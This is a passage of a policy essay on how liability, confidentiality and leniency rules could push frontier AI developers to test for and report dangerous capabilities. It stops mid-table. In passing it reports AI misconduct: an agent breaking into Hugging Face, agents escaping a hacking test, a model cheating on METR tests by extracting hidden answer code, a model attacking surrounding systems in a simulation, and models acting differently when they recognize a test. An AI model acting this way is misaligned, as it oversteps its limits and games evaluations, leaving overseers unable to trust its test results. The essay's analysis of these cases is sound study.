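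A law could also require safeguards, but it would have to specify how effective they must be. Suppose spending another $50 million on safeguards would reduce the remaining risk from 30 percent to 10 percent. Without relief, a developer facing a $10 billion liability would save $100 million in expected payouts, so it would buy the better safeguards. With half its liability forgiven, it would break even, and with full relief, it would lose $50 million by buying them.

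Lawmakers could instead increase liability for developers that don't test. In the example, a thorough test would become worthwhile once the liability for an untested model passed $5.6 billion. The developer would keep its existing reason to add safeguards, and victims would give up nothing. This would work only if courts could recognize an inadequate test.

### The dispute over private governance

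Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, made a detailed case for relief in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from liability for their customers' misuse of models. This protection would cover a terrorist's use of a chatbot, but apparently not an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which no customer had requested.

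Supporters of this approach think technical experts can set better standards than juries. A jury decides what a developer should have done years after the harm, often with little knowledge of the technology, while a certifier can say in advance which tests are adequate. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argued that its scheme combined reduced legal risk with flexible regulation. Fathom also hoped to become a certifier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, so it would have benefited from developers' demand for certificates.

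Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants AI developers to face more liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed holding them liable for some especially dangerous activities even if they had taken care, and requiring them to carry insurance. A developer that has to pay for harm has a reason to use everything it knows about its model, including dangers that aren't on any certifier's list. Weil told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible." The bill offered developers near-total protection from liability in exchange for meeting weak requirements.

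Exchanging liability relief for better testing works best when victims of a catastrophe have fairly good claims, which is also when they give up the most. Advocates of relief can reply that these victims have weak claims anyway, so they lose little. But if the claims are that weak, developers also gain little by escaping them, and few will accept burdensome scrutiny in return.

A narrower shield would avoid some of these problems. It could protect a developer only from punitive damages, and only for dangers that it had tested for thoroughly and disclosed. A developer that tested for cyberattacks but not biological weapons would remain fully liable for a biological attack. Victims could still recover their losses, so the developer would still have most of its incentive to add good safeguards. But fewer developers would volunteer, because the reward would be smaller.

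### What happened under earlier liability protections

The government contractor defense already links liability protection to disclosure. In 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because an escape hatch opened outward against the water. In the resulting case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about but the government did not.

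The Court explained that without the duty to warn, a contractor would have a reason to hide risks, because it might lose the contract by disclosing them and would face no penalty for staying silent. But the duty covers only dangers that the contractor knows about, so it does not reward a company for looking for them. The defense would probably not cover most AI purchases, since agencies usually buy general models whose design the government did not specify.

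Congress borrowed the government contractor defense for the SAFETY Act. A company selling anti-terrorism technology, such as a bomb detector or a stadium security system, gives the Department of Homeland Security evidence that the technology works. If the department approves it, the company's liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry. If the technology receives a higher level of approval, courts also presume that the defense applies. Victims can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the company's submissions, which gives the company a strong reason to be honest with officials.

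Companies have obtained hundreds of approvals, so they evidently value the protection. It is harder to tell whether the act made anyone safer, since some companies may have improved their technology to qualify, while others may have applied because theirs was already good. Courts have had little chance to apply the act, because its protections depend on the Secretary of Homeland Security finding that an attack was an act of terrorism. The casino company MGM invoked the act after a gunman fired on a concert from one of its Las Vegas hotels in 2017, but later agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, which left undecided whether the act applied.

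Medicine provides more direct evidence that limiting liability can make people less careful. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared five American states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that had not changed their rules. Rates of preventable harm to hospital patients rose in the five states relative to the others. Other studies of malpractice reform have found smaller effects or none. The size of any effect could also be very different for AI, because hospitals have many accidents to learn from, while a frontier developer may never have had a catastrophe.

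Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company loses its cap on damages if it fails to report a spill that it knew or had reason to know about. A similar rule for AI would deny relief to a developer that hid a test result or ignored obvious signs of a dangerous capability. The comparison is imperfect because oil on the water is much easier to notice than an ability that nobody has tried to elicit.

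### Harms larger than a company can pay

The worked example stops at $20 billion, but an AI disaster could cost far more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. In May 2026 Transformer reported that Anthropic was set to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. Even if Anthropic could sell itself at that price after a disaster as costly as Covid-19, which is very unlikely, the proceeds would cover less than 6 percent of the damage.

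Bankruptcy limits what a developer can pay after a disaster, so damage beyond the company's total worth does not increase its loss. For the same reason, a liability cap above that worth is useless as a reward for transparency. Complete immunity is still valuable to the developer, but it would deprive victims of the assets they could have collected.

Even unlimited liability does not ensure that a company can pay for the harm it causes. Japanese law made the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit, but after the 2011 accident the operator could not pay. The government had to finance the compensation and took control of the company.

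Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. Suppose a $50 million accident shows that a developer worth $900 billion took a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster. Courts could not collect about $15.1 trillion of that loss, so punitive damages reflecting the risk would be one-thousandth of that amount, or about $15 billion. American courts would probably not allow such an award, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit them to less than $500 million in this case.

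The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps operators' liability for large nuclear accidents and requires them to carry insurance. Each American nuclear power site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. After a serious enough accident, operators also give up many of their defenses, so victims can recover damages without proving negligence.

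The Price-Anderson Act gives each nuclear operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry created a body that inspects plants and shares lessons between them. American reactors later became safer and more reliable, but federal regulators had also tightened their rules, and operators feared that another accident could end public support for nuclear power. The effect of the act is therefore hard to isolate. The government also licenses and inspects every reactor, so the act does not rely on liability to produce information.

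If five frontier developers formed a similar pool, each might owe $4 billion after a $20 billion disaster, whichever one caused it, so they would have good reason to check each other's tests. However, the developer responsible would pay no more than its rivals, which would weaken its incentive to be careful. The pool could restore some of that incentive by charging higher premiums to developers with weaker tests, but only if its members showed it their results.

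## Confidentiality and leniency for developers who report

Legislators can protect a developer's report by keeping it confidential, limiting how opponents can use it, or reducing the penalty for what it reveals. Unlike a liability shield, which lets a developer pay less when its model hurts somebody, these protections leave the developer's liability unchanged. Victims can still sue, although they may have to do so without the report.

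Developers have reason to want such protection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies still decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts, so a developer that fears its report will be used against it can often write a vaguer one or none.

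### Five ways to protect a report

| Protection | Fear it removes | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records law | A journalist or rival will get the report from the government | Customers, researchers and victims may never hear of the danger |
| Exclusion from evidence | A plaintiff will read the report to a jury | Victims lose what may be the clearest account of what happened |
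| No use in enforcement | The agency that receives the report will use it to punish the company | Violations that officials know about may go unpunished |
| Reduced penalty for prompt disclosure | The company will pay the full fine for confessing | Part of the deterrent against breaking the rule |
| Antitrust cover | Officials will treat an exchange between rivals as collusion | Outsiders cannot see what competitors tell each other |

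California's SB 53 offers confidentiality by exempting developers' summaries of risk from internal use, their incident reports, and employees' reports of wrongdoing from the state's public records law. The text on Counsel Stack also limits access to the internal-use summaries to officials with a specific need to know. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal risk assessments, so the public gets less information than legislators once intended.

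The reporting section does not stop officials from using a report against the company that filed it. The Attorney General, who alone can seek fines under the act, may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports' exemption from public-records law doesn't by itself prevent a court from ordering a developer to give a plaintiff its own copy. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a developer to write an incident report as if an opponent might read it. This is easy to do because the developer has to provide only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the model was in internal use.

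Excluding reports from evidence in lawsuits would give developers more protection. In the United States, federal law bars both sides in a damages suit over an aircraft crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence. Victims can still use the underlying facts, such as the flight recorder's data. A similar rule for AI could exclude a developer's analysis of an incident while leaving its logs, emails and test results available to the court. If the rule also covered test results, a company could keep the most damaging ones out of court by attaching them to a report.

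Barring officials from using reports in enforcement carries the same risk. A company that expected an investigation could report everything it knew and then claim that officials had learned of its violations only from the protected report. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting officials act on evidence they obtain independently and by excluding deliberate violations from the protection.

### When reporting costs less than silence

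Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient a government needs to be. A company that has broken a rule compares the penalty it will pay if it reports with the penalty it can expect if it doesn't. Suppose California could fine a silent developer $1 million and had a 10 percent chance of catching it:

10% × $1 million = $100,000

The developer reports if the penalty after reporting is $100,000 or less. Setting the reduced penalty at $100,000 doesn't weaken deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay that amount either way. The government also saves the cost of investigating companies that confess. But if the chance of detection is only 1 percent, the developer reports only if the reduced penalty is $10,000 or less. If there is no chance of detection, the developer gains nothing by reporting,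 even if the government waives the whole penalty.

Publicity may cost a frontier developer far more than a fine. Suppose news of a violation would cost the developer $30 million in lost sales and lawsuits, and California forgives the whole fine if the developer reports. Reporting avoids an expected fine of $100,000 but raises the risk that the news will leak. Each extra 1 percent chance of a leak adds an expected cost of $300,000, so the developer should report only if it thinks the extra chance is below about one in 300. According to the same committee analysis, legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At $10 million, the developer could tolerate an extra leak risk of one in 30.

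Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done, but a developer may have to pay for a long test to find out what its model can do. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied companies in a similar position, which can choose whether to check their own compliance. They concluded that fines should depend on how hard a company looked for violations. Regulators often can't observe that effort, so Pfaff and Sanchirico considered substitutes, such as whether the company itself disclosed and corrected the violation. A developer that looked hard, reported a dangerous capability and added safeguards would then pay a smaller fine than one that never looked.

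### Who might expose a silent developer

Leniency works only if someone can find out what a developer is hiding. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies whose systems their agents had breached. Kara takes this as a sign of gaps in mandatory reporting. California might also hold confidential reports of incidents the public doesn't know about.

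Victims and outside researchers are good at noticing an agent that breaks into a system. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that developers had disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them. But victims and outside researchers are unlikely to notice a bad test result on a model that never leaves the company. A rival laboratory might get the same result from its own model and suspect what the developer is hiding, but couldn't prove it. An embedded auditor could prove it if the developer gave the auditor access to the test.

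Employees are the most likely source of reports. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them. In health care, where whistleblowers could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, and the study covers only frauds that were exposed. Still, the gap suggests that employees respond to rewards.

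California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report risks but doesn't pay them for reporting. Covered employees can sue a company that retaliates and ask a court for an injunction, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the act leaves out most employees, and legislators dropped contractors, some of whom may run or review dangerous-capability tests. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

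Securities law could provide financial rewards for reporting. Hoefer's article notes that Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. An employee who could show that a listed developer had misled investors about a dangerous model might therefore earn far more by reporting it than by staying quiet. Reporting a dangerous capability would probably earn the employee nothing if the company had not misled investors about it.

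According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest because he thought companies were building AI carelessly. His criticism was mainly about safety culture, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI hid particular test results. But it does show that people who write a company's disclosures may be willing to contradict it publicly, which management has to consider when deciding to leave something out.

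### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The best-known protected reporting system grew out of a plane crash and an earlier warning that had not been shared between airlines. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a Virginia mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

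The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975 but soon asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run it, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the accounts to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

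A pilot who files a report within ten days also avoids a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The violation must have been inadvertent and cannot involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rule.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never revealed who filed a report. The volume of reports shows that people will admit mistakes to a neutral body in exchange for limited protection, but it doesn't establish how much safer the system made flying, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how often a mistake occurs, since nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported.

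Frontier developers differ from pilots mainly in number. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name could be about almost any of them. But because there are only five or six leading developers, anyone who follows the industry could identify the company from a report about hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test. Removing enough detail to hide the company's identity might also remove what other developers could learn from the report.

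Individual AI employees are easier to keep anonymous than companies, because large developers have thousands of them. An engineer could anonymously report a skipped test to a neutral body, even if everyone could guess the company. The engineer would need protection from the employer as well as the government, since AI engineers have no license to lose but could be fired. Aviation's leniency for people who report also excludes accidents, so a similar rule for AI might encourage reports of near misses without protecting OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

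### Companies that report environmental violations

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a similar bargain to companies. Its audit policy, which it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, divides a penalty into a part that reflects the seriousness of the violation and a part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions avoids the first part entirely, but the agency can still collect the second. For an AI developer, the second part might be the profit from releasing a model before it had adequate safeguards.

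The company must discover the violation through an audit or a similar system, report it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. It must find and report the violation before the government or a plaintiff would have found it. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and those discovered through monitoring that the law already required. Companies that search systematically, beyond what the law requires, therefore benefit most. A company that discovers a violation by chance but meets the other conditions avoids only 75 percent of the penalty for the violation's seriousness.

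*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared disclosures under the policy with records of how regulators had treated the facilities. Facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently been inspected or faced another enforcement measure, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which leniency depends on a realistic threat of enforcement. However, the study was not an experiment, and inspectors may visit facilities that have more violations to report.

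In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations then improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. This evidence suggests that officials can treat voluntary disclosure as a sign that a company is policing itself and focus inspections on other companies.

The policy worked less well at uncovering serious violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared self-reported violations with those the agency had found by ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies might have had few serious violations to report, or they might have reported late paperwork and hidden anything worse. A count of voluntary AI reports could be misleading for the same reason. Fifty reports of agents ignoring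 minor instructions would be weak evidence of whether developers would disclose that a model could design a pathogen.

Large AI developers, like the companies that use the EPA policy, have lawyers and compliance staff who can weigh a discount against the chance of getting caught. But they face a much weaker threat of detection, because EPA inspectors can visit a factory and measure its emissions, while Cal OES has no power to examine a model. The European AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, so it is better placed to offer a discount that a developer would want.

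### The amnesty that produced thousands of late chemical reports

American chemical law, unlike American AI law, requires companies to report a danger before anyone is hurt. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must tell the EPA immediately. The duty applies even if the company stops selling the chemical.

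Companies often failed to comply. In 1991 the EPA offered them an amnesty called the Compliance Audit Program. A company that registered had to search its files for studies it should have submitted. It then paid a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each study of effects on people and $6,000 for most others, up to a total of $1 million. The ordinary maximum penalty was $25,000 a day, so a study submitted one year late could in theory have cost a company more than $9 million.

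More than 120 companies registered, and they sent the agency over 10,000 studies and reports. They paid about $22 million, or roughly $2,000 for each document. The companies had held much of this information for years while they were required to report it. Some companies probably sent marginal studies to be safe, so the total overstates how many serious dangers they had hidden.

The amnesty did not get every company to report. DuPont had evidence in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA learned of this only around 2001, from a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company on behalf of its neighbors. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million over its failure to report this and other information, without admitting liability. If the law had shielded the company's internal documents from that lawsuit,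 the EPA might have learned of the evidence even later.

This program is the closest of the three to the problem of dangerous capabilities. Chemical companies and AI developers both run tests whose results outsiders cannot see, and a bad result can threaten a valuable product. An AI amnesty would involve far fewer companies, so officials could negotiate with each one and read everything it sent. If California is right that OpenAI publicly reported only some of its loss-of-control incidents, an amnesty could produce useful reports of the others.

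An amnesty encourages reporting only if developers already had a legal duty to report, because a developer that broke no law by withholding a test result gains nothing from a promise not to fine it. Officials would also have to convince developers that the amnesty was a one-time offer, or some would withhold their next bad result in the hope of another.

### Federal promises in the autumn of 2026

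No federal law requires AI developers to report incidents or dangerous capabilities, as the Slovenian newspaper Delo notes in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The White House accord that six companies signed in September sets no reporting deadline and does not require them to notify regulators. In October the president's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer, but the group is not a regulator.

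That month three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Unlike most of California's categories, this one doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. The guidance also creates channels for reporting near misses and recommends that developers preserve evidence and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected.

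California could give this guidance legal force. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standards instead, and would violate state law if it failed to meet them. But California might stop receiving the reports, because the federal document need not require developers to send them to the state.

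In November the Super Intelligence Force moved from issuing warnings to recommending leniency, though accounts differ on who would benefit. According to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies that suffered cyberattacks because AI had overwhelmed their defenses. CNA likewise described efforts to help banks, energy companies and other critical industries come forward without fear of legal consequences. Citing Bloomberg, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News said in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* that the aim was to encourage AI companies themselves to report serious incidents. In that account, an unnamed official said agencies should limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension.

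Leniency toward victims of attacks, such as hospitals, could improve detection, because their reports may reveal that a model can do more than its developer has disclosed. Leniency toward developers could encourage them to report directly, but only if they had to report to receive it. If regulators agreed not to punish anyone, developers would gain no extra protection by reporting.

In the June executive order, the White House also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. Prosecutors would probably struggle to show criminal intent if an agent broke into a system without its developer's knowledge. Even so, the order makes no exception for developers that report such a break-in, and their lawyers might want one before letting engineers describe exactly what happened.

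### What developers tell each other

The same order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws. The clearinghouse is supposed to confirm the flaws and help get patches to the people who need them. Although it handles information about other people's software rather than about what a model can do, a developer that submitted hundreds of previously unknown flaws in a week would reveal a good deal about its model's abilities.

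The order offers participants no specific legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may provide some. It protects companies that share technical information about cyberattacks from certain lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests, and limits how regulators can use what companies share. In November, CNA reported that the act was due to expire in December. A method of bypassing a model's safeguards might qualify as cyber threat information under the act, but a test showing that a model could help make a nerve agent almost certainly would not.

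Developers already have a private arrangement for sharing such results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as ways around safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It therefore lets developers discuss a dangerous capability before any incident occurs.

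A warning through the forum can reach the people most able to act on it within hours. It can also make it harder to hide the danger from the government, because employees at several companies will know about it. But the public and most officials do not see what members share, and a developer outside the forum may build the same capability without being warned. Members might also withhold the most useful details, since explaining how a model acquired a dangerous ability could help a rival build a better product.

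Antitrust law probably allows companies to exchange test results. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law. An agreement between developers to delay their models is legally much riskier, because it keeps a product from customers. In the earlier example with two rivals, each would test if both agreed to pause after a dangerous result, so legal protection for that agreement could matter more to them than protection for sharing the result. Officials would need to supervise the agreement closely, or companies could use safety as an excuse to postpone competition.

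In April 2026 OpenAI asked for a hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share information about threats in real time, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. In the opening summary of its October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for better incident response and for governments to require developers to secure their systems, but it does not ask for confidentiality or leniency for developers that report.

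### Reporting a capability before an incident

A GovAI brief recommends that governments try out safe harbors for candid, early reports. It also recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and independent investigations of serious cases. The combination should work better than leniency alone, because developers that stayed silent would have something to lose. But a near miss is an event, so a high score on a biology test might not count as one, even if it showed that the model was extremely dangerous.

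The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would cover some such results. It would give outside evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, even if nobody had been hurt, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Developers would also have to report major safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). However, an evaluator might decide that a dangerous model on a secure server posed no imminent risk, and the 72 hours would not start until the evaluator had finished its work.

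A duty modeled on section 8(e) would apply to the developer and start when it obtained the information. If a test gave good reason to believe that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer would have to tell a technical agency, even if it had shelved the model. The agency could keep the method secret while publishing the type of danger and the number of developers that had reported it. Because there are so few developers, the agency might have to combine several months of reports to avoid revealing which one had reported.

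Leniency would have to work differently for a capability than for a violation, since a developer does nothing illegal by discovering what its model can do. The developer is more likely to fear an order to delay or withdraw the model than a penalty. Officials could not rule out such an order without giving up much of the benefit of the report. They could promise developers time to fix the problem first, as the EPA does with its 60 days, except when the danger is immediate. In June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its two models, and a developer deciding whether to report a dangerous capability would want a written promise of more time.

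Congress may take up some of these ideas in 2027. After Democrats won large majorities in November, Wiblin saw signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff and mandatory incident reporting to Congress could attract supermajorities (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A report to Congress would be harder to keep confidential than one to a small technical office. The duty Wiblin describes covers incidents, so a developer could still keep a dangerous test result to itself.

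## How rewards for passing can weaken the tests

Many of the rewards described so far, such as a government contract or a certificate, could go only to developers whose models pass. A developer can earn such a reward by building a model without the dangerous capability, or by testing too lightly to find it.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example receives $50 million for a clean result. The thorough test comes back clean 90 percent of the time, so the developer can expect to earn $45 million by using it. The quick test, which finds the capability only one time in five, comes back clean 98 percent of the time, which raises the expected earnings to $49 million. For a model with a 50 percent chance of having the capability, the developer can expect $25 million with the thorough test and $45 million with the quick one. The reward therefore favors weak testing more strongly when the model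 is more likely to be dangerous.

A reward for a thorough search would pay the same amount whatever the testers found. The developer would no longer lose the reward by finding a dangerous capability, though it would still want to avoid the resulting delay and the cost of safeguards. Such a reward is harder to run than one for passing, because only an expert can judge how thorough a search was, while anyone can recognize a clean result.

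### Weak elicitation and narrow tasks

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, so their engineers work hard to raise them. In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is more convenient, so engineers have less reason to try another prompt or build better tools. A team can weaken the test without cheating by stopping when the results look reassuring.

Tests that take little effort make it easier for developers to stop testing early. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The model answered 78.1 percent of the biology questions and 64.6 percent of the chemistry questions correctly, the lowest scores of the four models compared. Such questions measure only what a model knows. Scoring lower than other models is also weak evidence of safety if those models are dangerous.

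Anthropic (2026) said that its models now do well on most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those scores do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Developers also release more powerful models before such studies finish.

A narrow set of tasks can miss a capability even if the testers try hard. Testing a model alone doesn't show what a person could do with its help. Scale Labs, part of the testing company Scale AI, found that non-experts using a language model outperformed trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks. Single-prompt tests have a similar weakness. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a paper published on November 13 that a model may refuse a request at first but comply after several follow-up questions.

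### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers also have to decide how to score what a model does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

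Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. One reason is that only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

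METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It published all three estimates. A developer that would lose a reward if its model exceeded 24 hours could have published only the first estimate and truthfully said it came from the standard method.

### Thresholds that developers write and revise

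A developer that controls the threshold can pass without changing the test. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause development if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, but the company dropped that pledge on February 24, 2026. An executive argued that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

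Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises delay in some circumstances. For example, if Anthropic has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead.

The revision also replaced two thresholds for automating AI research with one. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the lower old threshold covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The new threshold covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the lower old threshold but not the new one.

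Anthropic has since issued three more versions, which took effect between April 2 and May 26, according to its list. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Revising a threshold makes a reward for staying below it unreliable, but it isn't evidence of bad faith, because the developer may have learned more about the risks.

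The best argument for Anthropic's change is that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that under the old policy he felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities." Crossing the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause while its rivals continued. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments, and he was defending a change he had wanted for a year. Still, his account is rare first-hand evidence that a high cost of delay (D in the earlier notation) can distort a developer's assessment of its own models.

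Dropping the pause lowers D, so Anthropic has less reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. But the finding may do less good if Anthropic responds with fewer safeguards.

### Early versions and models that recognize a test

A developer that earns its reward with one clean result has reason to test early and not test again. METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but testers who receive an earlier version may miss abilities that a model gains from further training. In 2024 Anthropic raised the amount of improvement after initial training that it would allow before a comprehensive reassessment from three months' worth to six.

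Some models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. They could follow rules more carefully than in ordinary use, or perform below their real ability. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR found the model's open misbehavior partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

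OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of tests, while OpenAI's next model, Astra, never did. OpenAI credits better training, and it may be right, but an outsider cannot tell from the score whether Astra would behave as well in ordinary use. A reward based on the score would be the same whether or not it did.

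### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen had to pass an emissions test to sell diesel cars in the United States. Its engineers wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the car's pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

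Researchers found the discrepancy by testing cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulators retested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesels for the next year, the company admitted what it had done.

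Volkswagen's engineers deliberately deceived regulators. An AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, so questioning its engineers might reveal nothing. For many dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make a nerve agent, testers also have no real-world check comparable to measuring a car's emissions on the road.

### What each remedy would reward

The table shows the developer's expected costs under several rules in the earlier example. Costs are in millions of dollars, and a minus sign means a gain. In every row after the first, the developer must add safeguards if it finds the capability.

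| Rule | No test | Quick test | Thorough test |
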